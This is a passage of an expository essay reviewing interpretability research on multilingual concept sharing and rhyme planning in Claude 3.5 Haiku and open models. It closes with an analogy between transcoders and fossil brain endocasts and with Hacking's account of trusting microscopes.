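Lindsey and colleagues tested whether they could change each part without disturbing the other two:

| Part | Features removed | Features added | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Opposites | Synonyms | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Size, on the word "small" | Heat, from the word "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
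| Language | The prompt's language | Another language | The original answer in the new language |

The researchers took the synonym and heat features from English prompts and inserted them into Haiku's processing of prompts in all three languages. This is a better test than counting shared features, because it tests whether Haiku uses them. If the synonym features were specific to English, we would expect them to have no effect on the Chinese prompt or to produce an English word.

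The synonym swap needed an unnaturally strong intervention. The researchers injected the features at six times their activation on the original synonym prompt, and the answer changed at about four times that activation, so they haven't shown that the features are enough at normal strength. But the answer changed at a fairly similar strength in each language, which would be surprising if the features worked mainly in English. An intervention that merely disrupted the model would also be unlikely to produce the right synonym in the right language.

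The features added in the first two swaps came from English prompts, so these experiments tested sharing in only one direction. If the concepts are language-neutral, features taken from a French or Chinese prompt should work equally well in the English one.

### The missing link through attention

The graph doesn't show how the features for opposites turn "small" into "large", which is the most interesting step. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this step to a change in where attention heads attend. A graph with frozen attention patterns can't show this change, so they drew the link as a dotted line. They say it could be seen as a kind of counterexample showing a weakness of their method.

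The swap from opposites to synonyms shows that these features help determine the operation, but not through what path. The antonym graph is therefore weaker evidence for a complete mechanism than the Dallas graph, where arrows connect every step. Kamath and colleagues later published a method meant to fill in such missing links.

### How much the languages overlap

To see whether the sharing goes beyond a few simple prompts, Lindsey and colleagues recorded Haiku's active features on paragraphs about many subjects, with French and Chinese translations that Claude had written. For each pair of languages and each layer, they calculated

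overlap = features active in both texts / features active in at least one

If two texts each activate 400 features and share 160 of them, they activate 640 distinct features in total, so the overlap is 160 / 640 = 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, since some features would be active on almost any text.

Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were much more widely shared across languages. This makes sense if the early layers convert words into concepts and the late layers convert concepts back into words.

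Overlap was also greater in Haiku than in a smaller model. The difference was especially clear for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which don't share an alphabet, so similar spelling can't easily explain the overlap in those pairs. Lindsey and colleagues take the comparison as a sign that more capable models have more general representations, but a comparison of two models is only weak evidence. A CLT's size also affects how finely it divides concepts, so the transcoders could account for part of the difference.

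A high overlap shows that the same features are active, but not that they have the same effects. The three swaps provide better evidence about what the features do, though they cover only a few prompts.

### English as the default output

Shared features don't affect all languages equally. In Haiku, the multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features that promote a particular word in a particular language.

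English quotation marks also work differently. Their features have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English "say large" features. Instead, they suppress features that would push the answer away from English, including one that promotes words for "large" in French and related languages and makes the English word less likely.

Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. On this account, Haiku answers a French question using concepts shared across languages, rather than translating the question into English and the answer back into French. The shared concepts lead to English words more easily than to words in other languages.

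### Multilingual transcoders for open models

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether shared features depend on English being the main training language. The researchers trained small 12-layer GPT-2-style models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other languages shared the rest equally. Another model received no English. They trained the CLTs on equal amounts of each language so that the features wouldn't favour the dominant one.

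For each feature, they calculated how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

score = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5

Here p_l is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language l. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores about 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. This held for every mixture of languages, and Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern. In the model trained without English, the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. The middle layers can therefore share features across languages without English in the training data. This sharing may require a certain depth, since models with only four layers didn't show the pattern.

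Harrasse and colleagues found that a small number of late features help select the output language. Some are active on 50–100% of the tokens in their language. Replacing one language's features with another's made words in the new language much more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually required further changes. This result is weaker than the clean language swap in Haiku, but it supports the same conclusion.

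Dominant languages had fewer of these very frequent features, which fits the idea that a default language needs less explicit support. Other parts of the models remained specific to one language, including most of the circuits for determiners (words such as "the"). A model also had to recognise a word before it could use a shared concept. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, and much of the computation in the first layers, up to layer 3, went into putting them back together.

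These results extend the claim to models whose training mixture is known, but they also rely on CLTs. Because a CLT has a limited number of features, it may use one feature for several languages where the original network has a slightly different representation for each.

### Shared concepts without a transcoder

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested for shared concepts by copying internal states between runs of a word-translation task. They could change either the concept that a model translated or the output language without changing the other. The models represented the output language at an earlier layer than the concept.

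In another experiment, they averaged a concept's representations across several languages and gave the average to the model, which then translated the concept better than before. If the languages had entirely separate representations of "cat", for instance, averaging them should have obscured the concept. The result makes sense if each representation has a common part, which averaging preserves, and language-specific parts, which tend to cancel out. The experiment didn't use a transcoder, so it is good evidence that the original networks have concepts shared across languages.

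But shared concepts can still be biased towards one language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports that interventions based on English text worked better than others, even when the model was supposed to answer in another language. If the concepts were neutral, interventions from every language should have worked equally well. The Haiku experiments did not make this comparison, since their synonym and heat features came only from English.

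The lean toward English also depends on the model. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) examined how two open models process factual questions in Chinese. English dominated the middle-to-upper layers of LLaMA2, while the same layers of BLOOM mixed several languages, including English, French, Spanish and German. The finding that English is the default therefore applies to Haiku and some other models, but not to language models in general.

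None of these experiments explains what makes attention heads attend to particular words in each language. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied this directly in the original network. Their method splits the information that makes a head attend to a word into separate signals, then removes the most important ones until the head stops attending to that word. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the correct next word is "Mary", and translated them into Spanish, French and Portuguese.

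The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components for all four languages, but the signals between those components were partly specific to each language. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. More closely related languages also had more similar circuits. Circuit distance had a correlation of 0.83 with the languages' distance in syntax and 0.88 with their distance in ancestry, and the values were similar in Gemma-2 2B.

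Franco and colleagues call the multilingual results suggestive because they cover only six pairs of languages. Three pair English with a Romance language and three pair two Romance languages, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between English and the Romance languages. The finding still matters for the antonym case because, if attention signals are partly specific to each language, the missing link from "small" to "large" may be less universal than the features it connects.

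A concept that two languages share may still differ from the one a model would have learned from a single language. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained only on English with models trained on English and one of eight other languages. It measures the position of 1,000 English concepts, such as "wedding dress", on 50 contrasts. In all 32 comparisons, these positions differed more between bilingual and English-only models than between English-only models trained from different random starting values. Different second languages could move the same concept in opposite directions. Counting shared features would miss this, because a feature that is active in both languages counts as shared even if the second language has changed what it stands for.

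## Evidence for planning ahead

In the Dallas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku used an intermediate concept to choose the next word. Lindsey and colleagues also claim that Haiku sometimes selects a word well before writing it, and writes the words in between to lead up to it. Their main example is a rhyming couplet.

### What counts as planning

Researchers can often predict what a model will write later by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* argues that successful prediction isn't enough to show planning. A probe could easily predict the later output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but continuing that sequence takes no plan. Probes can also pick up information that a model never uses.

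The paper therefore defines planning by what a representation causes. The model must represent a later word, or a concept such as a rhyme sound, before writing it. That representation must cause the model both to write the word (*forward planning*) and to choose earlier words that make the later one fit (*backward planning*).

After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This would be planning only if the representation also led the model to write "is", and the model would probably have written "is" for any state.

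Instead of planning ahead, a model could improvise, choosing a rhyming word only when the line is about to end. The couplet may look the same either way, so researchers have to examine what happens inside the model to tell which it did.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected Haiku to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the end of the line to produce "rabbit".

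In the graph for "rabbit", features on the word "it" activate features for the rhyme sound, which activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before Haiku has written any of the second line. These lead to features at the end of that line that promote saying "rabbit".

In a second graph, for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original network, Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote a line ending in the other candidate, "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

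The researchers also tested where an intervention has to take place. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from a different poem, at one token after another. This changed the last word only at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so there may have been little to suppress at other tokens. But the researchers also injected "green" at those tokens, and it had no effect.

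Researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku normally wrote a line ending in "peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include close synonyms.

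### What an injected word can show

The 25 poems show that Haiku can write towards a word the researchers chose, but not that it normally chooses one for itself. Without the intervention, Haiku would probably not have ended a line with "green" after one ending in "light", since the words don't rhyme. An injected feature might also act like a suggested topic, which an improvising model could work into its line, though a topic alone wouldn't explain why the word so often came last.

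The results for the carrot couplet fill most of this gap. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active without any injection, so Haiku had represented the candidates by itself. Suppressing "rabbit" changed both the ending and the words leading up to it, and the new line still made sense and ended in the other word the graph had identified. Disruption alone is unlikely to produce that result, so Haiku had probably been using those features. For this couplet, the evidence supports every part of the definition, with the usual reservation that the researchers chose how strongly to intervene.

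How often Haiku plans is much less certain. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They say that in the other half, the CLT may have lacked the right features or Haiku may not have planned. If every planned-word feature they found shaped its line, Haiku could have planned in anywhere from about half to all of the poems.

A successful injection is poor evidence that Haiku already had a plan for that poem. The injection experiment had a 70% success rate across 25 poems. If those poems resembled the others, injection also worked in some poems where the researchers would have found no planned word.

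### Plans that reach one word further

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* looked for simpler plans in the open Qwen-3 models. The researchers drew attribution graphs for five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features in each layer. The tasks require a model to choose a small word that depends on the word after it:

| Prompt | Next word | Planned word |
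|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) |

Of the 458 prompts that call for "a" or "an", only 105 need "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore scored the two words separately. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better on "an", and the 14-billion-parameter model was right on "an" more than 80% of the time.

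In the dog task, models smaller than 8 billion parameters mostly failed to write "is". They could do the subtraction, but they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". To choose the right verb, a model has to compute the answer and use it one word before writing it.

In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph for the first prompt, features for accountants activate features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of its mistakes. The same boost helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so the researchers think these models have an early form of the mechanism. Boosting random features didn't help. These interventions had little effect on prompts that need "a", perhaps because "a" is more common and a model can choose it by default.

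The accountant features normally promote "an" mostly through intermediate features such as "say 'an'", rather than directly because the two words often occur together. When the researchers boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but the researchers argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1".

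These results are good evidence that the larger models meet the definition, but the models plan only one word beyond the next word. The Spanish task went less well. Its planning features responded to the English word for the target, which has no grammatical gender and so can't help the model choose between "el" and "la".

### Rhymes without much preparation

The same researchers then tested for longer-range planning, using the opening lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. Its graphs show little sign of a plan when it begins the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

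The researchers tested for forward planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injecting those from another couplet. In the larger models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they could change without setting up the new rhyme.

They therefore removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines and had the model finish each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the altered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after that line. It produced the rhyme about equally often after either line, so the researchers conclude that these models plan forward but show little backward planning in couplets. The test may miss weak preparation, because the steering was already pushing the model towards the rhyme.

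A few of the 14-billion-parameter model's graphs contained shorter-range plans. For example, a "say 'night'" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". Injecting such features into the openings of children's stories sometimes made a model write a whole phrase leading up to the word, and larger models did this more often. But the features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

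In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They used sparse autoencoder features and set a similar standard, under which a planning feature has to promote the later word. Subtracting the feature early also has to change the next word, change something in between and remove the later word from the output.

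No feature met this standard. The features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last step, so Nainani and colleagues think Gemma improvised. They searched for features that promote a particular word, so they could have missed a plan for a rhyme sound.

They also applied it to 60 short Python problems that the model could solve, and found both planning and improvisation, sometimes within one solution. In one case, the model had to sort a list by the second element of each item, which Python indexes as 1. Suppressing features for "1" made the model close a bracket early instead of writing a comma and a sorting rule, and the "1" never appeared.

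Nainani and colleagues take this as evidence that the model wrote the comma because it was planning for the "1". But closing the bracket left no place for a sorting rule, so the "1" would have disappeared whatever caused the change. The evidence for a plan is mostly that the suppressed features promote "1", so it is weaker than the couplet result in Haiku. The researchers did exclude cases where the later word was already in the prompt or where steering produced nonsense.

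### Changing the rhyme without a transcoder

Researchers can test for planning without a replacement model by changing a network's whole internal state at one position. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, did this for 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected lines from ten rhyme families, such as words rhyming with "sing" or "light", and calculated

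steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the old rhyme)

They took the averages at the last word of the first line or at the line break. Adding the vector at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in models that already rhymed poorly. Adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

The result for the last word is weak evidence of planning. The state at the word "wing" has to contain some information about how "wing" sounds. Replacing that information is a little like changing the word in the prompt, and a model that improvised its rhymes would also rhyme with the new word. To rule out improvisation, researchers have to show that the choice of rhyme affects the words before it.

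Maar and colleagues tested this by giving models only the second line, without its last word. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with a first line ending in "brick". Without the first line, a model should produce a word with the original rhyme more often than chance only if the rest of the second line leads to one. All the models produced such words more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as well as unsteered lines led to the original one.

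In one couplet, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The change began after "above", several words before the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal and already present in models with 1 billion parameters. This seems to contradict the couplet results for the Qwen-3 models, which they also tested. The difference probably comes from the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and turned the steering off before asking for the last word, so even a slight hint in the wording of the second line could raise the score above chance. A phrase like "in a golden" may be enough, and a model could produce it by attending to the first line only when it is halfway through the second. Their result shows that models prepare for a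 rhyme, but not that they do so from the start of the line.

The study also included questions whose answers begin with "a" or "an". Steering at the end of the question changed the answer and shifted the choice of article in the right direction in all 23 models. This agrees with the finding that the accountant features influence "an", but the test is easier to pass, since a model can shift towards "an" without choosing it reliably.

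### A rhyme that is present but unused

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares what a probe can decode at the line break with what the model uses there. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model would later write. Larger models had more information about that word at the line break. In the Gemma-3 family, the probe's advantage at the line break over the first word of the new line rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

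They then copied internal states between pairs of poems whose first lines ended in different rhymes. Ma and Rui replaced the state at one position, in all layers, and counted how often the second line took the other poem's rhyme:

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
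| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Each figure comes from 100 lines based on only five pairs of poems, but the gap between Gemma-3 27B and the rest is far too large to be sampling error. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, a probe could find the rhyme at the line break, but replacing the state there had almost no effect. These models therefore represent the rhyme at that position without relying on it. Probe results alone would have suggested that they plan at the line break.

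In Gemma-3 27B, control over the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of lines. Replacing the whole state at the line break in the best single layer changed it in 63%.

Ma and Rui's result independently supports the claim that a line break can hold information that determines a later rhyme. But they measured only the rhyme, so the result doesn't show backward planning. It also leaves open whether the model normally reads this information from the line break or responds to it only when researchers insert it.

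### The line break in small models

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the Haiku steering experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six open CLTs. Its first prompts stopped just before the rhyming word. In each case, steering worked at only one position, which was at or next to the end of the prompt and never at a line break. Random features also had their greatest effect at the end, though that effect was much smaller. An effect confined to one position can therefore reflect where an intervention most influences the next word, rather than where the model chose its rhyme.

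Jacopin then ended the prompt at the line break so that the model had to write the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at the break put the injected word first in 703 of 720 lines but didn't change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was injected and "out" kept the original rhyme. In Haiku, the injected word usually ended the line, so simply making that word more likely to come next can't explain the Haiku result.

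Jacopin may also have tested the wrong features. He had no attribution graphs for these CLTs, so he chose features by the words they promote and could have missed features like Haiku's. He also ran a test on Gemma 2 2B that didn't use features. He took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word before the line break and replaced one poem's whole state at the line break, in every layer, with the other's. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that chance could explain.

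Jacopin considers three explanations for his results: planning may appear only in larger models, the CLTs may have missed it, or the small models may improvise. The last test makes it less likely that the CLTs missed planning, at least for Gemma 2 2B. But the test covered only the line break, and the results of Maar and colleagues and of Ma and Rui suggest that small models take the rhyme directly from the last word of the previous line. The models could still use that rhyme to prepare the end of the new line, so finding no sign of planning at the line break doesn't show that they improvise.

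### Planning a sound or planning a word

Most of these experiments on open models changed a rhyme sound, while the main claim about Haiku concerns particular words. A feature for a rhyme sound may only record what the model has just read. A feature for "rabbit" on the line break can't be a record of this kind, because the word does not appear in the first line of the carrot couplet. It could still reflect an association with "carrot", which is why its effect on the next line matters.

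Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models towards one word, "night" or "light", on a single prompt where both rhymed. Steering changed the chosen word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than they could get when steering towards a whole rhyme family. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models, which would fit the Haiku result.

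Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Llama-3 70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3 27B, but replacing Llama's state at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme. Ma and Rui don't know which difference in design or training is responsible.

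## What a cast shows about the thing that shaped it

Studying a network through a transcoder resembles the much older practice of studying extinct animals' brains through casts. Researchers use casts because brains almost never survive as fossils. A cast takes its form from contact with an original, as plaster does when poured into a footprint.

### How a brain leaves its mark on a skull

An endocast is a cast of the inside of a skull. The braincase grows around the brain and takes on its outline. In some fossils, sediment filled the empty skull and hardened into a natural endocast. Researchers can also make one. The Leakey Foundation's *Oral History* describes how the anthropologist Ralph Holloway put liquid latex into a skull, let it set and pulled it out through the opening at the base. Today, researchers usually scan the skull and fill the cavity digitally.

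An endocast copies the inner surface of the skull, which only roughly follows the brain because membranes and fluid lie between them. *Comparative Sulcal Morphology of the Late Miocene Fossil Ape, Rudapithecus hungaricus* (2026) therefore calls an endocast "essentially a blurry replica" of the brain's surface. The cast shows the brain's approximate volume and shape and some of the grooves between its folds, but also blood vessels and the joints between the skull's bones.

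Beaudet (2017) notes in *The Emergence of Language in the Hominin Lineage* that fossils give no information about structures below the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They also don't show how brain regions were connected. Even volume can be misleading, because a region that becomes more folded gains surface area, and possibly neurons, without taking up more space. *Dinosaur palaeoneurology* (2024) suggests that this happened to the cerebellum in birds. Two endocasts of the same size and shape can therefore come from brains that worked differently.

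### The groove on the Taung endocast

In 1925, the anatomist Raymond Dart described the natural endocast of a young *Australopithecus africanus*, an early human relative with an ape-sized brain, from Taung in South Africa. He believed he could see the lunate sulcus, a groove that in apes runs along the front edge of the main visual area, and it seemed to lie further back than an ape's. That would mean the regions in front of it, which combine different kinds of information, had expanded and pushed the visual area back. It would also mean the human brain began to reorganise before it grew.

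Holloway became the best-known defender of this view. According to *Obituary* (Sherwood, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), he had thought endocasts revealed little beyond brain size until he studied the fossils in South Africa. In an interview published by the Leakey Foundation (2025), he recalled looking at the original Taung endocast and concluding that Dart was right.

The anthropologist Dean Falk disagreed. In *The Taung endocast* (1983), a reply to Holloway, she introduced an index of how far forward the inner end of the groove lies and calculated it for chimpanzees, Taung and one other fossil. In *Interpreting sulci on hominin endocasts* (2014), she writes that Dart had mistaken the lambdoid suture, a joint between bones at the back of the skull, for the groove. She also reports that Dart recognised the mistake in a manuscript he finished by 1929 but never published.

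Holloway and two colleagues argued in 2004 that the suture covers the place where the lunate sulcus would be if it were in the human-like position. They said a groove in the usual chimpanzee position would conflict with other folds on the endocast. Falk replied that there is room for one there. She says most specialists now agree that the Taung endocast has no clearly identifiable lunate sulcus.

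The argument moved to a second endocast of the same species, Stw 505. Holloway, Clarke and Tobias (2004), in *Posterior lunate sulcus in Australopithecus africanus*, identified a lunate sulcus far back on it. Falk compared her own copy with a chimpanzee endocast and thinks the mark looks more like part of another groove, the lateral calcarine sulcus. She is a party to the dispute, so her history of it isn't neutral, but she printed the two readings side by side so that others could judge. She also cites a study of 220 human brain hemispheres that found no groove corresponding to the lunate sulcus of apes. If that is right, it's unclear what a human-like position for the groove would be.

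Recent work on living species slightly supports Holloway's side. *Atlas of cortical sulcal imprints on Pan endocasts* (2026) reports that the lunate sulcus is among the grooves that appear most reliably, and in the most consistent place, on the endocasts of chimpanzees and bonobos. If the Taung brain had this groove in the ape position, there was a good chance it would be visible on the endocast. But a missing mark is weak evidence, because a groove can leave no impression. Specialists also disagree about marks that do appear. In the *Rudapithecus* study, researchers could not confirm one groove that an earlier team had reported on a fossil ape's endocast, and found another that the team had not noted.

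### Checking endocasts against brains that researchers can see

The dispute lasted so long partly because nobody can look at the Taung brain. With living people and animals, researchers can compare an endocast with the brain that shaped it.

Labra, Mounier and colleagues (2023), in *What do brain endocasts tell us?*, gave 14 specialists, including Falk, a digital endocast of a living 34-year-old woman. It came from an MRI scan, and another scan in the same session showed her actual brain. The specialists received a list of 42 grooves and drew the ones they could find on five views of the endocast, without seeing the brain. Each drawing then received a score:

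score = (overlap + closeness) / 2

The score is the average of overlap and closeness. Overlap measures how many pixels the drawn line and the real groove share, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Closeness is 1 − d/100, where d is the average distance between them in pixels, with a minimum of 0. A score near 0.4 is poor, because a line that runs 20 pixels from the groove and never touches it scores (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4.

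Drawings of the central sulcus, one of the most prominent grooves in the human brain, averaged 0.38 on the left side and 0.42 on the right. About 40% of the specialists drew the superior frontal sulcus, near the top of the head, and their drawings averaged 0.26 and 0.30. Many drew it almost straight, although the real groove was not. Labra and colleagues suspect that specialists sometimes draw a groove as it usually looks in the literature instead of following the marks in front of them.

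The researchers then corrected the labels, so that each line counted towards the groove it actually followed. Most average scores rose to between 0.4 and 0.6. Labra and colleagues conclude that specialists can see the imprints fairly well but have trouble naming them. However, the scores improved partly because the corrected analysis left out lines that matched no groove and gave each remaining line the label that suited it best.

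Some of the lines they left out matter for the Taung dispute. Several specialists marked the same apparent grooves on the endocast where the woman's brain had none. Some of these marks ran along the lambdoid suture, the joint that Falk says misled Dart. Labra and colleagues doubt that the argument over the lunate sulcus will end until researchers make similar comparisons on samples of apes and humans. Their study covers one woman, so it can't show how much the errors vary from person to person.

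Software did better than the specialists at a simpler task, detecting curves without having to identify which grooves they were. Dumoncel, Subsol and colleagues (2021), in *Are endocasts reliable proxies for brains?*, used it on the endocasts and brains of five people. On average, 80% of the curves on an endocast lay within 10 millimetres of a matching curve on the brain, though 10 millimetres is a generous allowance.

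Volume is easier to measure than folds, but how well an endocast records it depends on the animal. Watanabe, Gignac and colleagues (2019), in *Are endocasts good proxies for brain size and shape in archosaurs throughout ontogeny?*, scanned 11 alligators and 14 chickens of different ages, once for the skull cavity and again after staining the brain with iodine. Their measurements give these averages:

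| Animal | Age | Number | Brain volume as a share of endocast volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alligator | Under 1 year | 4 | 88% |
| Alligator | 1–2 years | 5 | 73% |
| Alligator | 2–3 years | 2 | 54% |
| Chicken | 1 day | 4 | 74% |
| Chicken | Over 8 weeks | 4 | 91% |

A chicken's brain fills more of its skull as the animal grows, while an alligator's fills less. An endocast of 4,000 cubic millimetres from a grown chicken would suggest a brain of about 3,640, but one of the same size from a three-year-old alligator would suggest only about 2,160. The groups are small, and the staining may have shrunk some brains. In the youngest group of each species, the brain that filled the least of its skull had also received the heaviest staining, but Watanabe and colleagues saw no sign of substantial shrinkage in their scans.

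*Volume of the crocodilian brain and endocast during ontogeny* (Jirak and Janacek, 2017) found the same trend in other crocodilians. The forebrain filled 97% of its part of the cavity in embryos and 32% in the largest adults, though the embryos and the largest adults were from different species.

Watanabe and colleagues still found strong correlations between brains and endocasts in size and shape. They conclude that endocasts are unlikely to mislead researchers about large-scale trends in brain evolution. But a brain differed in shape from its own endocast about as much as members of one species differed from each other. Endocasts are therefore a much better guide to how birds differ from crocodilians than to how one alligator differs from another.

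### Measuring one thing through another

An endocast is a proxy, which means that researchers study it to learn about something else, its target. Climate researchers also rely on proxies. The proportions of different forms of oxygen in the shells of tiny sea creatures depend partly on the temperature of the water. *Stable isotopes in unstable times*, an essay on Extinct, a blog about the philosophy of palaeontology, recounts how Emiliani used this relationship in 1955 to estimate that equatorial oceans had warmed and cooled by up to 6 °C over past glacial cycles. He could do so because Epstein and colleagues had worked out a calibration, a formula that converts the measured proportions into a temperature.

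A mercury thermometer measures temperature indirectly, as a proxy does, since it shows the length of a column of mercury. The two differ more in how people deal with other influences on the reading. A thermometer's maker seals the mercury in glass, which physically keeps most of them out. Researchers who use the oxygen in a shell to estimate the temperature of an ancient ocean can't do this. The oxygen also depends on the composition of the seawater, which changes as ice sheets grow, so they have to estimate that effect separately and correct for it.

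The same reasoning applies to endocasts. Researchers can measure how much space fluid and blood vessels take up around the brain in an extinct animal's living relatives, and correct the endocast for it. The accuracy of the correction depends on how closely those relatives resemble the extinct animal. For a young dinosaur, a researcher would have to decide whether its brain filled the skull more like a chicken's or an alligator's, and then estimate the dinosaur's age.

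### Why biologists trust their microscopes

The philosopher Ian Hacking considered a similar problem in his 1981 article "Do We See Through a Microscope?" and in a chapter of a later book. Early microscopes produced many false images. Hacking recounts in *Microscopes* that the anatomist Xavier Bichat banned microscopes from his laboratory around 1800, and that scientists in the 1860s were still debating whether certain globules were part of living tissue. The globules turned out to be artefacts produced by the instrument. Hacking asks what later gave biologists good reason to believe what they saw.

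People can calibrate a microscope by looking at an object they made, because they already know what the image should look like. Manufacturers draw a large grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically and make a tiny metal copy. Under the microscope, the copy shows the same squares and letters.

When instruments that work differently show the same thing, that is also evidence that it is real. Hacking describes small dots that appeared in blood platelets under an electron microscope and might have been artefacts. His mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were. Researchers put slices of platelets on a lettered grid, so that they could find the same spot again under a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in exactly the same places, and Skaer changed his mind within five minutes. An electron beam and fluorescent light have almost nothing in common physically,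 so it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

Biologists can also interfere with what they see. They push a fine glass needle into part of a cell, inject a fluid and watch it come out where they expected. Hacking thinks people learn to see with a microscope more by doing such things than by looking.

Hacking gives less weight to theories of how the instrument works. Researchers once believed that a certain microscope showed the shadows of molecules. They later learned that its images came from diffraction, the bending of waves around obstacles, but they went on trusting the images. None of these reasons is conclusive, as Hacking says of the agreement between instruments, but they support one another.

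Fossil endocasts meet these standards only in part. Researchers can calibrate them on living animals, but they can't intervene on an extinct animal's brain. Two independent methods, such as latex casting and digital scanning, would both show the lambdoid suture of the same skull, but their agreement would prove only that the mark is on the bone, not that the brain made it.

### A transcoder as a cast of a network

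Comparing transcoders to casts is only an analogy, but it helps separate the reasons to trust a replacement model from the reasons to doubt it.

| | Endocast of a fossil | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to | The inside of a skull | The output of each MLP layer |
| What determines its form | Contact with the bone | Training for accuracy and sparsity |
| What it leaves out | The interior and connections of the brain | Attention, and whatever ends up in the reconstruction error |
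| Is the original available? | No | Yes |

Researchers train a transcoder to match an MLP layer's output. That match doesn't settle how the layer produces its output, just as a cast of the inside of a skull shows the outline of a brain but not how its regions were connected. The transcoder is more informative than the cast, because a skull preserves one outline of one brain, while transcoders have to match the responses of every MLP layer in the network to an enormous number of inputs.

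The most important reason to trust a transcoder less than a cast is the pressure for sparsity in its training. Labra and colleagues could not explain most of the false marks on their endocast, but nothing in the casting process favors neat marks. Training a transcoder favors solutions with few active features, which are also the easiest for people to read. When the original network computes something in a more complicated way, this pressure can produce a simpler account that is false, as with Olah's datapoint feature and the skipped step in the Boolean network. A clean graph can therefore result from a simple mechanism or from the training.

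People's expectations can add to the problem in both fields. The specialists in the endocast experiment tended to draw grooves straighter than they were. Someone labelling a feature may likewise see a familiar concept in it even though its pattern of activity is less tidy, as happened with one of Haiku's arithmetic features.

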